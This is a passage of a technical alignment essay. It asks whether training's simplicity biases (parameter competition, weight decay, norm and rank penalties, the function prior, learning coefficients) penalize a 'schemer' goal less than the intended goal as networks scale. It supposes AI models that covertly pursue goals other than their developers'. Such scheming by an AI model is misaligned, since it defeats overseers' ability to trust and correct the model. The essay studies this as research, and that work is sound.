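In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed most of the original data from a published graph and found that the original fit was poor, partly because the fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their own fit has A = 482.01 and α = 0.3478. With these constants, adding one parameter to a network with N parameters lowers the loss by about 167.6/N^1.3478. Each tenfold increase in N divides this reduction by about 22.

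The following figures are arithmetic from this formula, not measurements. The loss is in nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

| Parameters in the network | Price of one parameter | Price of 50 parameters | Price of a million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billion (10⁹) | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| A trillion (10¹²) | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 5.6 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ |

In the trillion-parameter network, the same extra complexity adds about 11,000 times less loss. Using k parameters for the goal adds a loss of α × (k/N) × (A/N^α). The share of the network that the goal takes up, k/N, falls by a factor of 1,000, and the loss that a larger network could still remove, A/N^α, falls from about 0.36 nats to 0.03. Carlsmith's comparison covers only the share of capacity, so it understates how quickly this penalty shrinks.

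Suppose the trillion-parameter network trains on 20 trillion tokens. By the same formula, having 50 fewer parameters raises its loss about as much as training on 1,100 fewer tokens, or perhaps two pages of text. Having a million fewer parameters is like training on about 22 million fewer tokens, roughly a millionth of the data.

The row for a trillion parameters is a long extrapolation, since the largest models behind the fit had about 16 billion. But the rate at which a parameter's value declines is fairly secure. The standard error of α is 0.02, and if α moves by two standard errors either way, the value still falls between 20-fold and 24-fold for each tenfold increase in size. The original constants also give values within about 5% of those in the table, because the correction mainly changed E and the data term. Kumar and colleagues warn that fitted constants can vary drastically with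 small differences in method, so the values in the table are less trustworthy than the trend.

The shape of the formula is also open to question. It makes the value of a parameter independent of the amount of data, which can't be right in general, because a very large network with very little text soon has nothing left to learn. The formula fitted only five runs badly, all with less than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and Besiroglu and colleagues left them out. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a law that ties the effects of model size and data together. On one collection of training runs, its error in predicting larger models was about a third of the Chinchilla formula's, although the two did about equally well furthest from the fitted data. A law of this kind could change the estimated value of a parameter at a trillion parameters, but it would have to be very different to stop that value from falling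 as networks grow.

A more serious possibility is that a goal's complexity grows with the network, which would help the penalty persist. The table assumes that a goal needs the same number of parameters in both networks. If the goal instead takes up a fixed share of the parameters, k/N stays constant and the penalty falls only about 2.2-fold for each tenfold increase in network size. This seems unlikely for a pointer, since its address barely lengthens as a network gains concepts, but it is more plausible for a goal spread over thousands of habits.

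Either way, competition for parameters penalizes complex goals less as networks grow, so Carlsmith's side of the dispute is right about this source of the penalty.

### When the price disappears in the noise

Training uses random batches of text, so it can't reliably favour a network whose advantage is too small to show up in the data. Assuming a certain amount of noise, we can roughly estimate how large the advantage must be.

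On the same text, the network with the simpler goal does slightly better than the network with the more complex one on some tokens and slightly worse on others. If these per-token differences have a standard deviation of s, the average difference over n tokens is uncertain by about s/√n. A real advantage smaller than s/√D can't be distinguished from noise, even with the whole training set of D tokens.

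Suppose s is 0.01 nats and each network trains on 20 tokens per parameter, which is about the best ratio for a fixed computing budget according to Besiroglu and colleagues. In a billion-parameter network, a saving of fewer than about 570 parameters is too small to distinguish from noise. In a trillion-parameter network, the threshold is about 200,000 parameters. The value of s is a guess, and if it were ten times smaller, both thresholds would be too. But for any fixed s, the threshold rises about sevenfold for each tenfold increase in network size, even though the larger network trains on more data.

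By this estimate, the penalty for a 50-parameter pointer is too small to detect in either network. The penalty for a million-parameter goal would show up quickly in the smaller network, but would take most of a trillion tokens to show up in the larger one.

The calculation assumes the advantage is spread thinly over all the text. If it were instead concentrated in a few places, where the freed parameters store a rare fact, the noise on other tokens would matter less. But the total advantage from 50 parameters over all 20 trillion training tokens is only about 16 bits. At 3 bits per token, that equals predicting about five more tokens perfectly. A fact that appears five times is hard to learn, given that the models in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments stored only half as much per parameter after 100 exposures as after 1,000.

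If the intended goal needs only a pointer, a large network with that goal and a large network with a schemer's goal have effectively the same value for this part of the loss. Any remaining preference for the simpler goal has to come from something else, such as a tendency to keep the weights small.

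## Work out the penalty from keeping weights small

Even if a complex goal barely worsens a large network's predictions, it may need larger weights than a simple goal, and training could avoid it for that reason. A function's minimum squared norm is the smallest sum of squared weights with which a given architecture can implement it. Under plain SGD, weight decay of strength λ amounts to adding λ/2 times the sum of squared weights to the loss. If two functions fit the data equally well, the one with the larger minimum squared norm therefore carries an extra penalty of λ/2 times the difference. Whether that penalty fades in larger networks depends on whether the difference shrinks.

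The idea that the penalty might not weaken as networks grow dates back to at least 2014, when *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* suggested that small weights do more than a small number of hidden units to keep a network's function simple. On this view, a finite network only approximates the "true" network, which is infinitely large.

### Hinges and bumps

The norm penalty has an exact formula for a network with one input and one hidden layer of rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so each hidden unit adds a hinge to the network's output, a line that is flat on one side of a point and has a constant slope on the other. The unit adds a × max(0, wx + b), where x is the input, w is the incoming weight, a is the outgoing weight and the bias b sets where the hinge bends for a given w.

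Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, proved that if the biases are free, the least norm cost of a function f is

cost(f) = the larger of ∫|f″(x)| dx and |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)|

The first term adds up every change in slope, whether upward or downward. The second adds the slopes at the far left and far right. This second term matters for functions such as a straight line of slope 1, which never bends but has a penalty of 2 because the network has to build it from one hinge facing right and one facing left.

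We can check the formula on a single hinge of slope 1. The two weights have to multiply to 1, and ½(a² + w²) is smallest when both equal 1, so the penalty is 1. For a hinge of slope s, the best weights are both √s, and the penalty is s. Penalizing squared weights therefore effectively penalizes the total slope of the network's hinges.

A triangular bump rises with slope 1, falls with slope −1 and then stays flat. Its slope changes by +1, −2 and +1, so its penalty is 4λ. Three hidden units can produce it, with penalties of λ, 2λ and λ. Using a fourth unit to split the middle hinge into two hinges of half the slope would leave the total unchanged, because each half would have a penalty of λ. The single hinge has a penalty of λ, so the extra penalty on the bump is 3λ whether the network has three hidden units or a million. The penalty from competition for parameters, by contrast, fell about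 22-fold for every tenfold increase in network size.

The same holds when a network has to fit data. Savarese and colleagues showed that once there are at least as many hidden units as data points, a finite network minimizes the same quantity as an infinitely wide one. They fitted 10 points with networks of 20 and 100 hidden units, and both reached the theoretical minimum penalty of 4.35. But the two networks learned different functions. Changing slope gradually adds the same penalty as changing it abruptly, so several functions had the lowest penalty.

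The norm penalty is therefore different from the number of parameters. A curve that goes from slope 0 to slope 1 in a thousand small steps needs a thousand hidden units, but its norm penalty is 1, the same as for a single hinge. The bump needs only three units, but its penalty is four times as large. So even if the intended goal takes a million parameters and a schemer's goal takes one, we can't infer that the intended goal has the higher norm penalty.

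*A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (Ongie, Willett and colleagues, 2019) extends the formula to several inputs. The penalty depends on how sharply the function varies along every direction, and it involves higher derivatives as the number of inputs grows. The number of hidden units still doesn't appear in the formula, because the network can have as many as the function needs.

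This analysis doesn't apply to a network that is too narrow, such as one with two hidden units, which can't produce the bump at all. Adding width can lower the smallest weight norm needed to represent a function but can't raise it, because a wider network can copy a narrower one and set the extra weights to zero. Widening a network that has too few units may therefore shrink the penalty on a complex function. Once the network has enough units, widening it further doesn't change the penalty.

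### Why depth matters when width does not

Adding layers has a different effect, which is easiest to see in linear networks. These have no ReLUs, so each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, and the whole network is equivalent to the product of those matrices. A matrix stretches its inputs by different amounts along perpendicular directions. The stretch factors are its singular values, and its rank is the number of them that aren't zero.

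In a two-layer linear network, the norm penalty is the nuclear norm of the product matrix, which is the sum of its singular values. As with the hinge, the two layers together can stretch an input by σ if each stretches it by √σ, and half the sum of the squares of those two factors is σ. The network with the smallest penalty uses one hidden unit for each nonzero singular value and leaves the rest at zero, so the penalty is the same at any width at or above the rank.

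With L layers, each layer only has to stretch by the L-th root of σ. Jacot (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks*, gives the resulting cost, which he credits to Dai and colleagues:

cost = L × (σ₁^(2/L) + σ₂^(2/L) + …)

This is the whole sum of squares instead of half, which doubles every figure but doesn't change the ratios. We can compare a matrix whose only nonzero singular value is 2 with one that has two singular values of 1.

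| Layers | One singular value of 2 | Two singular values of 1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 5.7 | 8 | 1.41 |
| 8 | 9.5 | 16 | 1.68 |
| 16 | 17.4 | 32 | 1.83 |

With two layers, the two matrices have the same penalty. In deeper networks, the rank-one matrix has the smaller penalty, and as depth increases, the ratio of the penalties approaches 2, the ratio of the ranks. Adding layers therefore strengthens the preference for low rank, and adding width does not weaken it.

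Jacot found something similar for deep networks with ReLUs. He defines a function's bottleneck rank as the smallest number k such that one can compute the function by first reducing the input to k numbers and then getting the output from them. In a very deep network, most layers only carry these k numbers forward, and each adds k to the penalty. He proves that the penalty per layer ends up no higher than the bottleneck rank, and conjectures that the two end up equal.

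Jacot's results don't depend on width either, provided the network is wide enough. For N training examples, N(N + 1) units per layer are always enough, which is about a million units for a thousand examples. Jacot notes that far fewer sometimes suffice. But no language model comes near the guaranteed width for its pretraining data, so growth could still be weakening the penalty on complex functions during pretraining. Post-training uses small datasets, so it comes much closer to meeting the theorem's conditions.

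A function with low bottleneck rank can still be complicated. Jacot points out that a rank-one function can fit any finite training set by placing each input at its own point on a line and then mapping each point to its answer. An extremely deep network with the smallest possible weights would do roughly this, even if the true rule needed several variables. With more data, a network has to be deeper before this happens.

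Rank also seems unlikely to distinguish a schemer's goal from the intended one. A function's rank can't exceed the number of its outputs. If a network represents a goal as a single score for how good an outcome is, that score has rank one (unless it is constant), whether it counts paperclips or measures how well the outcome meets the developers' wishes. A preference for low rank would then favor neither goal, and depth would matter only through the computations around the score.

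### Skip connections and experiments on rank

Unlike the plain networks above, transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have skip connections, which add each block's input to its output. A block with all its weights at zero therefore passes its input on unchanged, so carrying information forward adds nothing to the penalty on weight size.

Boix-Adsera (2025), in *On the inductive bias of infinite-depth ResNets and the bottleneck rank*, worked out the weight-decay penalty for linear networks that have skip connections plus an input and an output matrix. Suppose each block has two matrices, as in the feed-forward layers of a transformer, and weight decay acts equally on every weight. In the limit of many blocks, a singular value σ adds σ to the penalty if it is at most 1, and 1 + ln σ if it is larger. The matrix with two singular values of 1 has a penalty of 2 at any depth.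 The matrix with one singular value of 2 has a penalty of 2 with no blocks, 1.83 with one block, 1.74 with four and 1.69 with infinitely many.

So with skip connections, the ratio rises only from 1 to 1.18, and a single block accounts for much of that change. The preference for low rank is stronger if the penalty on the blocks is much weaker than that on the input and output matrices. Width again makes no difference once it reaches the rank of the matrix. Boix-Adsera cautions that training may not find the solution with the smallest weights, so these calculated penalties only approximate the preference in actual training.

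*The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks* (Huh, Mobahi and colleagues, 2021) is fairly consistent with this. It measured effective rank, which is high when a network's internal features spread evenly over many directions and low when a few directions dominate. Among networks that fitted the training data perfectly, the deeper ones had a lower effective rank after training. In linear networks with skip connections, the effective rank stopped falling after about eight layers.

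Some of their deep networks favored low rank so strongly that they failed to fit the data. Shallow ReLU networks learned high-rank linear functions perfectly, but deeper ones still made errors whatever the training settings. Those networks had 64 units per layer. Huh and colleagues remark, without giving figures, that the effect seemed more pronounced at larger widths, which is the opposite of what one would expect if width weakened the preference for low rank.

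It is less clear that small weights explain these results, because that experiment used no weight decay. In another, on the CIFAR-100 image dataset, Huh and colleagues replaced each layer of a network with a chain of four linear layers, which adds parameters but doesn't let the network represent any new functions. Accuracy rose from 57.0% to 63.5%, whereas an ordinary penalty on squared weights left it at 57.0%. They suspect the cause is the number of parameter settings that give low-rank features, which is covered in the next section.

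The preference for low rank isn't universal either. *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks* (2022) identifies some deep networks in which an idealized form of gradient descent favours low-rank solutions, but proves that in other cases it has a substantial chance of ending far from one.

### Training without a penalty on weights

Even without weight decay, gradient descent can favour functions with a low norm cost. Jacot notes that the norm cost also describes training with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, which measures how little probability the model gives to the right answer. Once a classifier gets every training example right, it can reduce this loss further just by scaling up all its weights. The weights then grow without limit, but their direction, meaning their sizes relative to one another, gradually settles. Training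 tends towards directions that separate the classes by the widest margin for a given norm, which favours functions with a low norm cost.

This argument applies only to a network that fits all its data. A language model in pretraining never does, because text is partly unpredictable, and scaling up the weights would make its wrong guesses more confident and increase the loss on them. The argument could apply to fine-tuning if developers train on a small set of examples many times.

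Another bias toward simplicity appears much earlier in training. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2024) studies classifiers with one hidden layer that start from very small weights. At first the output is close to zero for every input, so all the examples affect the hidden units equally strongly, and the units barely affect one another. Each unit grows exponentially, at a rate that depends on which combination of inputs it responds to. If one combination makes units grow at twice the rate of another, the first kind of unit will have grown a millionfold when the second has grown only a thousandfold.

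Tsoy and Konstantinov proved that a few directions dominate the network early in training, and that they depend on the data, not on the width of the hidden layer. A wider layer only makes it more likely that at least one unit will align with each direction. As the weights grow to normal size, the network keeps behaving like a much smaller one with a single unit per direction. For one type of dataset, they also found that the bias toward few directions gets stronger later in training.

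Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, obtained a stronger result for infinitely wide networks. If a straight-line boundary on one input feature separates the classes, then under certain technical conditions training ends with a network that uses only this feature, no matter how many other, more complicated features would also separate them.

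These theorems cover networks with one hidden layer, trained by an idealized, continuous form of gradient descent, and the first also requires very small initial weights. In this setting, they count against the idea that a preference for simplicity must fade as a network widens, since one doesn't depend on width and the other holds at infinite width. But they concern which input features a classifier uses, which is a different question from which goal a language model has.

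### Wide networks whose weights barely move

If the starting weights are larger, a very wide network can fit its data while barely changing any of them, which Morwani and colleagues call the lazy regime. The hidden units respond to roughly the same features as they did at the start, and training mostly changes how the network combines their outputs.

In this regime we can calculate how far the weights have to move. Close to the starting point θ₀, the output changes almost linearly with the parameters:

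f(x; θ₀ + Δ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x)·Δ

Here Δ is the movement of the parameters and ∇f(x) is the slopes of the output with respect to them. Suppose training has to change the outputs on the training examples by the amounts in a list y. The smallest squared movement that achieves this is

‖Δ‖² = yᵀK⁻¹y

where K is the neural tangent kernel, a table that holds, for each pair of examples, the inner product of their slopes. Gradient descent on the squared error ends at this smallest movement, for the same reason that it reached the smallest-norm solution in the example with two weights.

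Under the standard scaling of the starting weights, a hidden unit is about as active in a wide layer as in a narrow one. K sums contributions from all the units, so it grows in proportion to the width, and the squared movement falls as 1/width. Suppose the output has to rise by 1 on some input, and every hidden unit has an activity of 1 on that input. With 100 units, raising each outgoing weight by 0.01 is enough, and the squared movement is 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01. With 10,000 units, each weight only has to rise by 0.0001, and the squared movement is 0.0001.

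If one function requires four times as much squared movement as another in the narrow network, it also requires four times as much in the wide one. Both amounts fall as 1/width, so their ratio stays fixed.

Both answers about size are right here, and which one matters depends on whether the two functions have the same loss. If developers add a penalty on movement, the penalty shrinks with width, and in a very wide network even a slight difference in loss would outweigh it. But if the losses are equal, gradient descent finds the simpler function because it needs less movement, whether the squared movements are 0.01 and 0.04 or a hundred times smaller.

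The same arithmetic gives a rough norm penalty for a pointer. Suppose a concept appears as a pattern of activity over a layer of n units, each with activity h. The smallest weights that turn this pattern into a signal of strength 1 are 1/(nh) each, so their squares add up to 1/(nh²). This sum depends on how strongly the concept is active, not on how many parameters the network needed to build it. With 10,000 units and an activity of 1, the sum is 0.0001, and halving the activity makes it four times as large.

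If the layer becomes ten times as wide, the weight penalty on each pointer falls tenfold, so the ratio between the two penalties stays the same. A network that is ten times as wide has about 100 times as many parameters. Over that range, the weight penalty shrinks more slowly than the penalty from competition for a fixed number of parameters, which falls about 500-fold.

This ratio may not favour a schemer. The intended goal comes up throughout training, so the network may represent it more strongly than it represents paperclips or gold coins. Pointing to the intended goal would then take smaller weights. This is a guess about activity levels, but it shows that a preference for small weights could persist at every network size without helping schemers.

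The penalties for the hinge and the bump didn't fall with width because they included every weight in the network, even those that determine how the hidden units respond. The pointer's penalty includes only the weights that connect an existing concept to behaviour. The pointer is probably the better comparison for a goal that reuses concepts from pretraining, while the hinge and the bump are closer to a goal that the network has to build from nothing.

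Zhao's warning about theorems on very wide networks applies to the lazy regime, because language models learn new features in pretraining. Morwani and colleagues think the other regime, in which features change, is more relevant to how networks perform in practice.

### Growing weights and normalization

Everything so far assumes that training keeps the weights small, at least relative to what the function needs. But Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) found in *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training* that transformers' weights grow. Across 104 saved versions of T5-base, an early language model with 220 million parameters, the weight norm grew roughly as the square root of the number of training steps. The norm also grew in smaller transformers that they trained themselves. In preliminary tests, it kept growing at the usual weight decay strengths, and only unusually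 strong decay stopped it.

They attribute the growth to the direction of T5's training steps, most of which were nearly at right angles to its current weights. By Pythagoras's theorem, a step at right angles adds its squared length to the squared norm of the weights, so steps of roughly constant length make the norm grow as the square root of the number of steps.

Merrill and colleagues argue that large weights can also make a network simpler. As the weights grow, a transformer's attention, which determines how much each token draws on the others, becomes all-or-nothing. Each attention component picks out the best-matching position or averages evenly over several that tie. A network limited to these operations can compute less than transformers in general can. T5 had come close to this all-or-nothing state, and the smaller transformers that Merrill and colleagues trained had reached it. They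 also found that small versions of standard models tended to be closer to it than medium-sized ones. This pressure toward simplicity might therefore weaken as models grow, although they mention differences in initialization and training objective as other possible explanations.

A more basic problem for the norm argument is that transformers use layer normalization. This step subtracts the average from the activities in a layer and divides the result by its overall size. Suppose three units have activities of 1, 2 and 3. Subtracting the average gives −1, 0 and 1, and dividing by the size, √2, gives about −0.71, 0 and 0.71. If we double the weights that feed these units, the activities become 2, 4 and 6, but the normalized values stay the same.

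Weight decay can therefore shrink those weights indefinitely without changing what the network computes, so their contribution to the norm penalty can be arbitrarily close to zero for every function. If normalization followed all the relevant weights, a network could produce the bump with weights as small as those for the hinge, and the difference of 3λ would disappear. This would happen in small networks as well as large ones, so this objection is different from the claim that size weakens the penalty.

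Weight decay still affects training in such a network, mainly by changing the effective learning rate, which is how far each step turns the weights. Let r be the norm of the weights before a normalization step. The slope of the loss is always at right angles to these weights, because rescaling them doesn't change the loss. The slope is also inversely proportional to r, so we can write its length as g/r. With step size η, each step then adds η²g²/r² to the squared norm, while weight decay removes about 2ηλr². The two balance when

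r⁴ = ηg²/(2λ)

At that point a step of length ηg/r turns the weights by an angle of about ηg/r², or √(2ηλ). With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the angle is 0.01 radians, or about 0.6 degrees per step. Quadrupling the decay doubles the angle. Neither the network's width nor the complexity of its function appears in this formula. Language models usually train with the Adam optimizer, which rescales the step for each parameter, so the details differ.

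This agrees with a caution that Merrill and colleagues take from Goldblum and others, who questioned whether small weights are beneficial in themselves. Weight decay may help mainly by changing the path training takes.

*Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) describes a method that could in principle show how much of a norm penalty remains. The method treats the trained weights as if they minimized the loss plus a hidden penalty, and estimates the strength of that penalty. If the penalty were on squared weights, the gradient of the loss would have to point opposite to the weights. For weights just before a normalization step, the gradient is at right angles to them, so the estimate should be zero. For other weights, applying the method to the same architecture at several widths would directly test whether the hidden penalty changes with size.

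Normalization doesn't cancel the scale of every weight. Larger weights in the output layer, which turns the final activities into scores for each token, make those scores more extreme. Normalization also doesn't cancel the adjustable scale factors that usually follow it. In many transformers, each block adds its output to a running total, which is then normalized. Doubling every contribution leaves the normalized total unchanged, but doubling only one block's output gives that block more influence. Weight decay can therefore still discourage a function that needs one block to dominate. If a goal depends on weights like these, some of the norm penalty on it remains.

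Weight decay may also favour low rank independently of the norm cost. Galanti, Siegel and colleagues, in *SGD and Weight Decay Secretly Minimize the Rank of Your Neural Network*, found that training with SGD and weight decay pushes weight matrices towards low rank. This effect was stronger with smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger decay, all of which make the steps larger or noisier relative to the weights. Developers often train larger language models with larger batches and lower learning rates. If the finding carries over to transformers, those choices would weaken the preference for low rank in larger models, even if the extra parameters themselves had no effect on it.

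## Work out the penalty from counting parameter settings

Training could also disfavour a complex goal because few parameter settings produce it. Guess-and-check sampling, a training method that draws every weight at random and repeats until the network fits all the training data, isolates this effect. It has no gradient, step size or weight decay, so if it still favours simple functions, the reason must be that more weight settings produce them.

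The prior over functions, P(f), is the probability that randomly drawn weights implement the function f. Guess-and-check throws out every network that doesn't fit the training data, but the remaining functions keep their relative probabilities. If a schemer and a model with the intended goal behave identically in training, the odds between them are the ratio of their prior probabilities. The effect of network size depends on how it changes that ratio.

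### Why simple functions leave weights free

*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) explains the principle with computer programs. Suppose a program is a string of random bits, and the computer stops reading at the first end marker. A given 20-bit program, including its end marker, has probability 2⁻²⁰, because the later bits can be anything. A given 40-bit program has probability 2⁻⁴⁰. The shorter program is therefore about a million times as likely, whether the string has a hundred bits or a billion.

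This preference comes from the unused bits. If we listed every valid program once, without its unused bits, and picked one at random, every program would be equally likely, whatever its length. In a neural network, a hidden unit with an outgoing weight of zero has no effect on the output, so its incoming weights can take any values, just as the unused bits can.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, measured the prior in a small network. The network had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLUs, and one binary output. Seven binary inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The network had about 2,000 parameters and could express almost all of these functions.

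They drew up to 10 billion sets of random weights and counted how often each function appeared. The r-th most common function had a probability of roughly 1/(89r), so the most common one came up about 1% of the time. It would almost never appear if all functions were equally likely. All the common functions were simple by a measure related to file compression, which gives low scores to repetitive output tables. This measure doesn't depend on how often a function appears, so Belrose and Pope's complaint that "simple" may be just another word for "likely" doesn't apply to this result.

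Valle Pérez and colleagues also argue that P(f) should hardly change as a network gains parameters, once it can express all the functions. Their theoretical limit is

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK + b)

where K is the complexity of the function, and a and b are constants that depend on the network. They expect these constants to vary little. This is an argument, not a measurement across sizes, and small changes could matter. If a fell from 1 to 0.9, a 50-bit difference in complexity would count for only 45 bits.

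A standard result about very wide networks supports them. If the random weights are centred on zero and suitably scaled, the outputs on any finite set of inputs approach a fixed Gaussian distribution as the network gets wider. The probability of each way of classifying those inputs therefore approaches a fixed value, and so does the ratio between any two of these probabilities. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that this Gaussian approximation worked well for networks of finite width.

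It is harder to show that the prior affects trained networks. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) tested this by changing the prior. The researchers used the same seven-input task but replaced the ReLUs with tanh activations, which make the preference for simplicity weaken as the initial weights get larger. They trained the networks with a variant of SGD on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested them on the rest. Networks with a weaker preference made many more mistakes on simple target functions, and every network did badly on very complex ones.

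The same experiments show that random weights can still produce a complex function even when each simple function is more likely than each complex one. The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K. In the network with the strongest preference for simple functions, the probability of each function fell about as fast as the number of functions grew as K increased, so each level of complexity had roughly the same total probability. In the network with the weakest preference, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but random weights nearly always produced a complex function because there were so many more of them.

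This matters for Hubinger's decision to compare only the simplest model of each type. With a prior like the one Mingard and colleagues measured, the simplest schemer would be far more likely than any single complicated schemer, but the complicated schemers together might be as likely as the simplest one. Comparing only the simplest schemer with the simplest model that has the intended goal would then leave out much of the probability for both types.

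### The chance of copying a narrow network

We can calculate a limit on the prior for some functions. Buzaglo and colleagues consider a wide "student" network with random weights and ask how likely it is to match a narrow "teacher" network. The student has one hidden layer and no biases, and each of its weights takes one of Q values, including zero, with equal probability.

One way to match the teacher is to copy it exactly. Let d₀ be the number of inputs, d₁* the number of hidden units in the teacher and d₁ the number in the student. For d₁* of the student's units, every incoming and outgoing weight has to equal the teacher's. All the other units need an outgoing weight of zero, but their incoming weights are free. This fixes d₀d₁* + d₁ weights in total, so

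probability of matching the teacher ≥ Q^−(d₀d₁* + d₁)

The table compares a teacher with two hidden units to one with three, using 10 inputs and Q = 4. Each fixed weight is then worth 2 bits. A bound of 240 bits means a probability of at least 2⁻²⁴⁰.

| Hidden units in the student | Two-unit teacher | Three-unit teacher | Gap | Gap as a share of the smaller bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 240 bits | 260 bits | 20 bits | 8% |
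| 10,000 | 20,040 bits | 20,060 bits | 20 bits | 0.1% |

The odds between two functions depend on the gap in bits between them, and a gap of 20 bits means odds of about a million to one at either width. This holds even though the extra unit becomes a negligible share of the total as the network widens, much as Carlsmith's million parameters did in a large network.

The bound fixes which units in the student do the copying, but a fairer count would include every choice of units. There are d₁ − 2 times as many ways to place three units as two, which reduces the gap by log₂(d₁ − 2) bits. The gap is then 13.4 bits (odds of about 10,700 to one) with 100 hidden units and 6.7 bits (about 105 to one) with 10,000. This correction is arithmetic on the formula, not a result from Buzaglo and colleagues, and it still counts only exact copies. Taken literally, it would remove the gap at about a million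 hidden units and reverse it in wider networks.

Exact copies are a poor guide at such widths, though. In a student with 10,000 hidden units, about 7,500 outgoing weights will normally be nonzero, so networks with only two or three are extremely rare. Most networks that compute either function probably do it differently, for example with units that cancel one another or several units that together compute what one unit could. A classifier also only needs to get the sign of its output right. The lower bound falls by 2 bits with every unit added to the student, whereas under the Gaussian result the true probability of a classification can settle at a fixed value. A gap between two lower bounds doesn't establish that the probabilities differ or show how any difference changes with width.

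Buzaglo and colleagues developed the bound for another purpose, to show that a random network that fits enough data usually gets new examples right. The amount of data required depends mostly on the teacher's size and only weakly on the student's. For deeper networks, their bounds depend strongly on the details of the architecture.

In a plain deep network, the penalty this bound puts on a more complex function grows with width. A copied unit must have zero incoming weights from every unit in the layer below that the teacher doesn't have. An extra teacher unit in the second hidden layer therefore fixes one weight for every student unit in the first, plus a bias. With Q = 4, that adds 202 bits if the student's first hidden layer has 100 units, and 20,002 bits if it has 10,000.

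The result is different if each unit also has a scale factor that multiplies its incoming signal. Setting an unwanted unit's scale and bias to zero switches it off, so the weights from it to the copied units no longer need to be zero. The extra unit then fixes only the weights that connect it to other units in the teacher. If the teacher has three units in the layer below and three in the layer above, that is six weights, or 12 bits, however wide the student is.

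Batch normalization and weight normalization, two common ways to stabilize training, include scale factors of this kind. Buzaglo and colleagues think similar results may hold for attention layers without layer normalization, but most language models use layer normalization.

Random sampling doesn't always favour sparse solutions either. In another experiment, they sampled linear diagonal networks, which write each weight as a product of several numbers, on a task whose true solution had a single nonzero weight. Products of two or three numbers helped little compared with ordinary weights, and only longer products produced a clear preference for sparse solutions.

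### The learning coefficient

If weights are continuous, random weights essentially never match a given function exactly, but we can ask how likely they are to come within a small error ε of it. For small ε, this probability shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. A lower λ means a simpler function, because more of the nearby weight settings work almost as well.

Suppose a model has two weights and its error is w₁² + w₂². The settings with an error below ε form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. If the error is just w₁², the second weight is free to take any value and the settings form a strip of width 2√ε, so λ = ½. Reducing the permitted error a hundredfold shrinks the disc's area a hundredfold but the strip's tenfold. Each weight that has to take a particular value adds ½ to λ, while a free weight adds nothing. Networks also have intermediate cases, such as when at least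 one of two weights must be zero.

The learning coefficient comes from singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models with many equally good parameter settings. The theory describes Bayesian sampling, a gentler version of guess-and-check that makes badly fitting weights less likely instead of rejecting them outright. A region of parameter space around one solution has a free energy of approximately

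F = nL + λ log n

where n is the number of training examples and L is the loss per example at that solution. Lowering F by 1 makes the region about 2.7 times as probable.

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula to a choice between a simple, misaligned solution and a complex, aligned one. Suppose the simple solution's λ is lower by 10 but its loss is higher by 0.001 nats per example. Bayesian sampling then favours the simple solution up to about 117,000 examples, and the complex one after that. If the two losses are equal, it continues to favour the simple solution, by a margin that grows with log n.

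The formula includes both of Carlsmith's frames. The term nL accounts for any added loss, and λ log n ranks solutions with the same loss. In the pointer estimate, the 50 extra parameters increased the total loss by about 16 bits, or 11 nats, over all 20 trillion training tokens of a trillion-parameter network. But if the intended goal needs 50 more weights to take particular values, its λ is higher by 25, and λ log n rises by about 770 nats. A larger network would reduce the 11 nats of added loss but wouldn't necessarily change the 770 nats from λ log n.

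A difference that is tiny as a share of capacity could therefore still decide which goal a model gets. But the calculation makes some large assumptions. Pointing at a complicated concept may fix exactly as many weights as pointing at a simple one, which would make the difference zero. The formula also describes a fixed model in the limit of unlimited data, and nobody knows whether 20 tokens per parameter is close enough to that limit.

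The other large assumption is that training resembles Bayesian sampling. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that SGD often doesn't find the most probable parameters. They cite experiments by Carroll and others on small transformers, where training first approached a general solution with a low learning coefficient, then moved to a memorized one with a higher coefficient. Bayesian sampling would make a similar switch as the amount of data increased.

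### A linear network in which width removes the preference

The difference of 25 would persist only if a wider network still needed the same number of extra weights to take particular values. We can check this in a linear network with one hidden layer, because its learning coefficient has an exact formula. According to *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (2024), Aoyagi and Watanabe derived it in 2005 for all input, hidden and output widths and all ranks.

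Take 10 inputs, 10 outputs and h hidden units, and suppose the network has to implement a matrix of rank r. Let s = h + r. If s is at most 20, the formula becomes

λ = (40s − s²)/8, plus 1/8 if s is odd

and for larger s, λ stays at 50. The table compares a matrix of rank one with a matrix of rank two. Its last column gives the difference in λ log n for a million examples, converted to bits.

| Hidden units | Parameters | λ for rank one | λ for rank two | Difference | Preference for rank one |
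|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 14 | 18 | 4 | 80 bits |
| 10 | 200 | 40 | 42 | 2 | 40 bits |
| 19 | 380 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 bits |

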